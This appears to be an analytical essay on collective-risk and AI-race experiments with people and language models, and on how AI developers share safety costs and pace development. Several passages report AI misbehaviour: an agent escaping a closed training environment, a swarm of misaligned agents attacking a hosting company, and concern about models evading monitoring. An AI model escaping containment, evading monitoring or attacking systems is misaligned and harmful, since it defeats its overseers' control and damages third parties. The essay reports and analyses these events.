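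When private protection was unavailable, 78% of groups solved the problem together. Groups cooperated less as private protection became cheaper. At 45 units, the same price as a fair share of the joint solution, no group with equal wealth solved the problem together, and 93% of players protected themselves. Someone who has bought private protection gains nothing from the others' contributions, so this is not free-riding. It isn't wasteful at that price either, because four players spend 180 units whether they protect themselves separately or together, but at a price of 75, separate protection costs them 300.

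When two players had 120 units and two had 60, the poorer players put more of their money into cooperation than anyone else and were also the most likely to lose everything. The richer players often gave nothing to the joint solution, and the poorer ones could not pay for it alone. How much the richer players gave depended largely on how much they cared about other people's welfare, which the researchers measured in a separate task.

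Malthouse and others found the same pattern in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (2026). The University of Warwick's *International study highlights the costs of allowing the wealthy to opt out* puts the number of participants at about 7,500 students. Each group of two rich and two poor players had ten rounds to fund a public solution or private ones. Across the 34 countries, 62% of rich players and 32% of poor players bought private protection, and only 15 of 1,151 groups relied wholly on the public solution. Poor players put 40% of their money towards the public solution, compared with 31% for rich players. The odds of losing everything were more than five times higher for the poor. Groups that invested more in the public solution in the first round were more likely to adopt it.

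This complicates the case for larger stakes, because a player with more to lose also has more reason to want private protection. In Gross and colleagues' game with equal wealth and a private price of 65, a player with 90 units keeps 25 for certain by buying protection, or 45 by paying a fair share if the group succeeds. Contributing to the group is better if its chance of success is above 56%. Now suppose the player also has an asset of 810 units that would be lost in the same disaster, making the stake ten times as large. Private protection then leaves 835 units for certain and a successful group leaves 855, so contributing is better only if the group's chance of success is above about 98%.

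No AI developer can buy protection against a catastrophe that destroys the economy it depends on. For smaller disasters, such as an accident that leads to lawsuits and a ban on certain products, a developer might buy insurance or move assets beyond the reach of creditors. Exposing developers to shared losses will encourage them to invest in shared safety only if these options are unavailable or expensive. Otherwise, the richest developers are likely to use them first.

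### From student groups to companies

Risking tens of euros is a poor substitute for risking a company's survival. Participants had usually received the money only minutes before they risked it, and none of them could lose their savings. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, players earned about $20 on average, half of which was a fee for turning up. Such experiments reproduce the proportions of a decision, such as contributing half of what a player has, but not the experience of possible ruin. They also do not show how a board would weigh a loss to the company when its shareholders could spread their risk across many other investments.

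Success rates do not carry over from one laboratory to another. Three of the experiments gave each player €40 and each group a target of €120, and made the expected loss from giving nothing equal to the fair share of €20. The target was reached by one group in ten in Milinski and colleagues' experiment, eight in 21 in Waichman and colleagues', and five in ten in Tavoni and colleagues', where a computer made everyone's first three contributions. Those forced contributions gave players a slightly better reason to continue and perhaps made the target look achievable. Comparisons within an experiment, where only one condition changes, are therefore much safer to apply to companies than the success rates.

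Companies might respond to stakes more precisely than students do. A finance department can calculate the company's expected loss and would probably not pay half the bill just because an equal split looks fair. Unequal exposure, which had a weak effect in the experiments, could then have a stronger effect among developers, with the most exposed paying more, as equilibrium analysis predicts. But such companies would also lack the generosity that kept contributions at $101 when the prediction based on self-interest was $11. It is unclear which change would matter more.

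Doubt about the danger is another obstacle to cooperation. In the experiment where cooperation collapsed, players who said in a questionnaire that they were more sceptical about real climate change had contributed less, even though the game's rules fixed the consequences of failure. AI developers disagree about the danger itself, and they have no experimenter to tell them the odds. If a company thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible, raising its stake may have no more effect than raising the stake of a player facing a 10% risk.

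Half of Milinski and colleagues' groups lost the game at a 90% risk, although their members knew the target, could see every contribution and would each have been €16 better off by succeeding. Developers have larger staffs and more time, but their problem is much less clearly defined, so a large shared loss cannot by itself guarantee that they will cooperate. Developers who invest in safety can also lose customers to rivals who don't, whereas players who contribute in these games give up only money. Experiments on AI races add this competitive loss.

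## Experiments that put people and language models in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play rival companies in a race. Each of the 340 people who completed the experiment played one race online against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

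Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe choices carried no penalty until the end of the race, when a setback could wipe out everything a player had earned in it. Only the winner, or either player in a tie, faced this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

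### How people responded to a higher private risk

Before collecting any data, the two researchers registered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but people did not. The table shows people's choices from the second round onwards alongside the average earnings of players who never change their choice, calculated with the paper's formulas and an expected race length of nine rounds.

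| Cap on the risk of a setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | People's choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

On these figures, the higher cap should have mattered a great deal. Suppose a player must choose between always Safe and always Unsafe, and thinks the rival is choosing between the same two strategies. Under the 60% cap, always Safe is better only if the player is at least 68% sure that the rival will choose it too. Under the 90% cap, the player needs to be only 3% sure.

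But players decided one round at a time, and the temptation to choose Unsafe in any one round barely depends on the cap. In a level race, a single extra Unsafe choice turns a tie into a win, which is worth 50 points. Over nine rounds, that choice raises the winner's risk of a setback by about 7 percentage points under the 60% cap and 10 under the 90% cap, for an average loss of roughly 7 and 11 points respectively. The sums were also small, and each player had only one race, so nobody could learn from a setback.

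The null result counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Given the sample sizes and how much individuals varied, the true difference could still be about six percentage points in either direction.

People chose Unsafe more often under the 10% cap than under the other two, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added this cap after seeing the first results and collected its data later, from a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, and allows for partners influencing each other.

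### Copying a rival and falling behind

The researchers then looked for other explanations of people's choices, using exploratory analyses that they had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In a second analysis, which accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the effect was much weaker among players who had themselves just chosen Safe (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect those differences.

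The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern did not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict how they raced.

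If companies also copy their rivals, a developer that sees a rival being cautious might hold back more than it would under a higher private penalty. That fits the race models in which firms slow down only because each can see the other slowing down.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice. Always Safe never survives, because a rival can play Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step at little risk. When players strongly favour strategies that earn more, the most common strategy is always Unsafe at a 10% cap, opening Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and opening Safe and then copying at 90%.

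Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that it predicts 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe choices for the three caps. People showed no comparable drop. The model comes close to their behaviour only when imitation is much noisier, so it is better at explaining how copying can sustain risk-taking than at predicting the effect of a larger stake.

### Why this was not a test of shared losses

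The setback in this race is close to individual liability, since players could lose money only through their own Unsafe choices. It also gave them a reason to lose the race on purpose. Under the 90% cap, a player who matches an always-Unsafe rival from the start earns about 7 points on average. A player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps about 17. Falling behind would not protect a player from a disaster that ruined both companies.

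The experiment provides little evidence about how people act when their losses depend on the whole group's choices, because a player's Unsafe choice never put the rival's money at risk. Nobody had a financial reason to care how safely the rival developed. Every participant also had a rival, so the results cannot show that competition made people insensitive to the cap. Solo players facing the same risks might have responded to the cap just as weakly.

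### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human participants. Five were small models built for low cost, two from OpenAI and three from Google's Gemini family. The others were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself, with ten races per cap for the five small models:

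| Player | Unsafe choices, 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the private risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Claude Sonnet 5 was cautious overall, choosing Unsafe 22% of the time in the first five rounds.

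People varied far more than any model did. The first five rounds of every race were sorted into eleven common types of play, and the human participants showed all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's races and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two types, each starting with a round in which both players chose Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices depended much less on what the rival had just done. A model that matches people's average may therefore still respond differently from people to a new incentive.

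Describing a company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse usually affected the models' choices more than the cap did. It raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer delegated such decisions to a language model, its instructions might therefore influence them more than the money at stake would.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano were tested in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate fell steadily as the cap rose. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competition.

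Some models may have misunderstood the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, so if a model's choices changed little with risk, it may have been indifferent to the risk or may have miscalculated the payoffs.

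### Language models in the collective-risk dilemma

The race had no shared losses, but Huynh and colleagues tested language models in the collective-risk dilemma. Groups of six copies of one model played Milinski and colleagues' original game at eleven levels of risk, from zero to 100%. Each player's fair share was again 20 units, which is worth paying only if the risk is above 50%.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | At 10% risk | At 90% risk | Groups that reached the target, all risks |
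|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% |

Four of the five models contributed almost the same amount whether the expected loss from failure was 4 units or 36. Human groups in the same game never reached the target at the lower risk and reached it half the time at the higher one. A strong dislike of risk could explain why a model contributes when the risk is 10%, but not why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed when there was no risk.

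Part of the problem was that the original prompt did not state the players' goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave a full share at 10%. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Three models could usually identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

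A single player could also make a group of reliable contributors fail. Qwen3-235B typically paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups just missed the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B player replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups did. A group that pays exactly what the target requires will miss it if one member stops paying near the end, however much its members stand to lose.

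Other studies of language models provide less evidence about stakes. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 models on six games, including a collective-risk game, but according to Huynh and colleagues that game used only one level of risk. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for a version in which everyone receives a fixed benefit if at least half the group contributes. The prompts asked for either selfish or public-spirited strategies, and simulated users then copied whichever did well. In groups of four, 18% of users ended up with public-spirited strategies and the population achieved 57% of the possible gain in welfare. In groups of 64, the figures were 9% and 23%.

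More capable reasoning would not necessarily help. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free riders in public goods games. Language models are cheap to test in large numbers, but so far they are poor substitutes for people, let alone companies, in research on how stakes affect behavior.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the size of a loss that rivals share while they race. The race of Fernández Domingos and Han could test this with only a few changes. Each player would receive £25 at the start, separate from the race earnings. Instead of the private setback, a disaster could take some or all of this money from both players at once. Its probability would be 90% multiplied by the share of the pair's choices that were Unsafe. The amount each player could lose would be £0, £1, £10 or the full £25, depending on the pair.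 Only this amount would differ between pairs, because everyone would start with the same wealth and face the same prize, rules and risk.

The stakes need to be large enough for a null result to mean something. With the original race payoffs and a nine-round race, players who care only about average earnings would face these incentives:

| Sum exposed per player | Incentives |
|---|---|
| Less than £0.20 | Both players do better if both always choose Unsafe |
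| £0.20 to £2.80 | Both would gain from always choosing Safe, but each does better by always choosing Unsafe |
| £2.80 to about £21 | Always Safe beats always Unsafe, but one Unsafe choice that wins the race still pays |
| More than about £21 | Even one Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival does not pay |

The last threshold is so high because the winner takes the whole prize. A single Unsafe choice gains about 51 points, or just over £1, and adds only five percentage points to the shared risk. An experiment that put only £1 or £2 at risk could therefore find no effect because the stake was too small to outweigh the prize. Reliably detecting a change of six percentage points would take about 240 people per treatment, and somewhat more because partners influence each other.

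Two further treatments would make the results more useful. In the first, players would risk the same sums but lose them only through their own Unsafe choices. Each player would then control all of their risk instead of half, so each pound at risk should deter Unsafe choices twice as strongly. If people were instead more careful when the loss was shared, the likely reason would be concern for the rival or fear of the rival's carelessness. In the second treatment, players could spend race earnings to lower the risk for both companies. This would test whether a larger shared stake also makes rivals pay for safety work that protects them both, an option missing from Fudenberg and Koh's race model, where firms can only slow down.

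## What developers contribute to shared safety while they compete

Players in these experiments contribute points or pounds, which the experimenter counts. AI developers contribute money, published research, access to their models and, since the autumn of 2026, time. The money is the easiest to count, although the best-known figures are for money promised.

### Money, research and shared testing

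Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. That October the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a separate $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, without announcing how much each would get.

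All three were pledges, so they show what the donors meant to give, not what researchers have received. The Forum's figure also combines company money with philanthropy, so it does not show how much any one developer contributed.

The joint fund is tiny compared with the harm it might prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $100 billion, $10 million of research would repay society if it lowered the probability of that event by at least 0.01 percentage points. If developers bore 1% of the damage, the same research would repay them as a group only if it lowered the probability by at least 1 percentage point.

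Published research comes closest to the textbook public good. Anthropic's strategy depends on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Rivals also write papers together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has four authors from Apollo, a safety research organisation, and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper's framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common in a model, and any developer can use it to look for the causes of misbehaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment, and published the results in August 2025.

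None of this work requires a developer to delay a product or lose a customer, so it is weak evidence that a developer would accept either for shared safety.

### Time as a contribution

Restraint is a greater sacrifice, and until recently developers mostly talked about it rather than practicing it. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories and describes every company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

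Amodei's September essay turned this into a three-step plan. Each developer would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, a hostile commentary, that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

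Two developers have since reported actual delays. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment at OpenAI, and the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time. Anthropic had no such incident before its delay. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

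Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Most AI progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does.

Anthropic made a second change that could matter more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The wait is an experiment, but if it lasted throughout the takeoff period, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law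 requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. By the same model, that would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These estimates include only postponement, so Anthropic's six weeks may be worth more than two or three days if the company uses them to make its next model safer. Some of that benefit reaches everyone, because a thief who fails to steal the weights cannot run the model without its safeguards. But the weights are also among Anthropic's most valuable commercial property, so it would have good reason to guard them even if it did not care about anyone else's safety.

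### A threshold that nobody has set

In the collective-risk dilemma, everyone usually knows the target. The nearest thing to a target for AI developers is the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published on November 30. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that they did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

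They do suggest a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. On December 4 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Kaplan welcomed the idea but found three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out in detail:

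- Loss misses what a model learns after pretraining, when developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and this would cost it almost nothing.
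- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments of this kind contributed to recent incidents.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another problem Anthropic raised in its reply, which is that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

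Even a shared limit on loss would be hard to set. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A limit set for OpenAI couldn't be applied to Anthropic until someone tested both companies' models on the same text.

People disagree about how much restraint is enough, and not only because they use different measures. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

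Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests how much this matters. Suppose developers think the necessary delay is between one and ten years, with every length equally likely. Until their total delay reaches one year, adding six weeks doesn't reduce the chance of falling short. After that, each additional six weeks reduces it by about 1.3 percentage points. For a developer that cared only about its own average wealth, the possible loss would have to be nearly 80 times the cost of those six weeks to justify adding them. If the six weeks postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the possible loss would have to be well over a thousand times the cost.

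These figures are based only on delay, and better alignment research would shorten the delay required. Still, the calculation suggests that an agreement on what counts as safe enough could increase cooperation more than moderately raising what developers stand to lose.

### What rivals can see

Laboratory players usually see each contribution as soon as someone makes it. A developer's rivals can read its papers and its announcements of grants, but they can't easily check a delay. A delay is a contribution only if the developer would otherwise have gone ahead, and outsiders can't observe what it would have done. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, in which case it would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public promise would give employees a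 reason to expose a fake pause.

Capabilities are also partly hidden. The Anthropic loss curve that Kaplan published included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Rivals therefore learned about the August model at least three months after it was made.

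Firms may be able to keep pacing despite a lag of three months. In the examples above based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could do so with a lag of about nine months under fierce rivalry, and with a longer one under weaker rivalry. But those examples don't cover an AI model that speeds up its developer's AI research or escapes from a test environment before deployment.

Computing power is not a simple substitute for measuring capability. The Chinese report also quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. A rule that applied only to larger training runs would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

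Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy so far. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to pace AI development, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Apollo Research has announced a pilot to work towards the same arrangement at OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

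As Karpf says, an evaluator without legal powers cannot force a developer to do anything. But in the race models, when one developer breaks the agreement, its rivals punish it by speeding up. An evaluator can make that threat credible just by reporting what happened, provided the report reaches the rivals quickly. This is a reason to publish evaluators' findings about internal progress, which a developer might prefer to keep confidential.

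The exchange of loss curves shows that developers respond to each other's openness. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on November 22, and Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later, describing this as "responding in kind". The exchange resembles the copying that Fernández Domingos and Han saw in their race experiment, though a developer gives up much less by disclosing a curve than by delaying a model.

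### The price in market position

A developer that holds back also loses ground, because customers, staff and investors can go to whoever is ahead. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI's September pause had "a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month gap.

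It is unclear how much Anthropic will lose from the delay. Continued research makes the delay less effective at slowing development, but it also reduces Anthropic's loss, since the company can apply six weeks of improvements to the model it trains in January. If Lifland's estimate is about right, Anthropic may lose some weeks of sales from a new model but fall behind by much less in what it can build.

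Before these delays, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one developer would change which company led but would not start the wider deliberation it considers necessary (statement reported in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This argument fits the threshold game, in which one player's contribution alone does not change the outcome.

The game also leaves out some returns on contributing. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good recruits and rivals copy those practices to compete for them. Candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice are encouraged to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has every reason to believe this account, but the mechanism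 is plausible. It lowers the net cost of contributing, at least for practices that outsiders can see and value.

It also gives a developer a reason to stay ahead. Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence over the others, though he acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses invented figures to argue for continuing. If a company believes that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and 60% in a rival's, stopping alone looks unwise. This argument depends on the company believing its own system is safer, as each player does in the dangerous case in Tan's model. With a difference of 20 percentage points, every extra billion dollars at stake adds $200 million to the expected value of being first. A larger shared loss could therefore make such a company less willing to slow down alone,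 while making a binding agreement more attractive.

### Developers outside the agreement

The game also has a fixed membership, whereas any agreement among the leading developers would leave out some capable companies, and some of those may be close behind. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

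If the American companies stopped improving their models and a Chinese developer six months behind advanced at the American companies' previous pace, it would catch up in about six months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability determines the danger, so the Chinese developer would add nothing to the risk until it caught up. A six-week pause would end well before then, but a one-year pause would last about twice as long as the catch-up period, and a two-year pause about four times as long.

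The outsider might take longer than this if it depends on the leaders. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation, so they have less to learn from if a leader stops releasing better models. Dearnaley suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder for Chinese companies. That would also help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI now feel able to slow down.

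An American law could require every developer in the United States to keep the same pace, but it would not bind a company in China. Lifland thinks that because the American lead is short, a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small probably requires an international agreement. He thinks the United States should pause to show China that it is serious about negotiating one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He gives international coordination a smaller role in the November essay.

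Developers outside a bond or shared insurance pool matter more than their market share suggests. Such a scheme would raise only its members' losses, which is not enough if safety requires restraint from every capable developer. It might even strengthen an outsider's bargaining position, because members would have more to lose from a disaster and so more reason to offer concessions.

### Shared exposure or commercial interest

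The restraint of autumn 2026 may show that developers already feel exposed to each other's failures. Amodei's September essay was partly a response to an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei admitted that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and urged every developer to act as if the worst one had happened to it, when Anthropic could have used the attack to advertise its own record. A company might behave this way if it expected a competitor's accident to harm it too.

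But the harm Amodei stresses would fall largely on the public, and someone can care about that without having money at stake. Commercial motives could also produce much of the same behavior. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and Lotz notes that the November essay appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. For instance, a rule requiring expensive evaluations would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a new competitor.

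The timing of the flotation is weak evidence by itself, because selling shares doesn't train a model, although the proceeds can pay for training one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes does not. Commercial motives alone don't easily explain the six-week delay, if the delay was real, because Anthropic could have earned much of the same goodwill with a cheaper gesture. They explain the evaluators, the essays and the loss curve more easily.

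These events tell us little about how developers would respond to a larger stake. Amodei says he wants to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. In the terms of the game, both are reasons to think that r, the risk of loss, had risen. Nobody had deliberately increased a, the further wealth that developers would lose.

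Amodei's November essay calls for rules that would bind all developers and for keeping existing liability law, under which responsibility "should be apportioned based on fault" (as quoted by Mowshowitz). Under this individual liability, a careful developer would pay nothing for a careless rival's disaster. Anthropic already expects such a disaster to hurt its business, but Amodei, its chief executive, has not proposed increasing that exposure.

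## What AI developers and their owners could lose

The leading AI developers have a lot to lose by market value. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But most of that value rests on hopes of future success, and slowing down could destroy some of it, just as an accident could. It is therefore hard to work out what a developer has at stake from its share price alone.

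### The developers' finances

The revenues and operating results below are for July to September 2026. Google's figures are for its parent company, Alphabet, and SpaceX's include its rocket and satellite businesses as well as the AI division that makes the Grok models.

| | Revenue | Operating result | Approximate value | Future commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0bn | loss of $13.5bn | $1.25tn (sought) | $750bn for computing by 2030 |
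| Anthropic | $16.8bn | loss of $0.6bn | $1.5tn | $630bn–$800bn for computing |
| Alphabet | $127.6bn | profit of $40.6bn | $2.3tn | $924bn of purchases, $131bn of leases |
| SpaceX | $14.6bn (AI: $7.6bn) | profit of $2.8bn | $1.8tn | – |

OpenAI's figures are the least certain because it has not yet published accounts as a listed company. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report based on investor documents, gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Adding this pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that Dina (2026) quotes from the Financial Times, alongside Anthropic's loss of $567 million, in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The valuation is a target that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls unverified. The commitments come from Radar Digital's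 *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from $630 billion in Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* to about $800 billion in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that a fall of more than 11% in Alphabet's share price wiped out over $280 billion, which implies the company's total value. SpaceX's value follows from the share price and number of shares implied by Gerut's (2026) *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Meta was worth slightly more than Anthropic when Anthropic sold its shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

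Revenue is not a stake, since costs may use up all of it. An accounting loss is also a poor guide to the stake. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Tully explains that almost all of it came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares. Excluding that rise and other non-cash costs, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

An AI developer's owners could lose the value of the company, and victims could collect mainly its cash and whatever else it could sell. The company's commitments to suppliers reduce both amounts. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, but Tully calculates that 70% of its $630 billion in computing contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. After a disaster, its suppliers would claim the same money as the victims.

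### A stake that depends on racing

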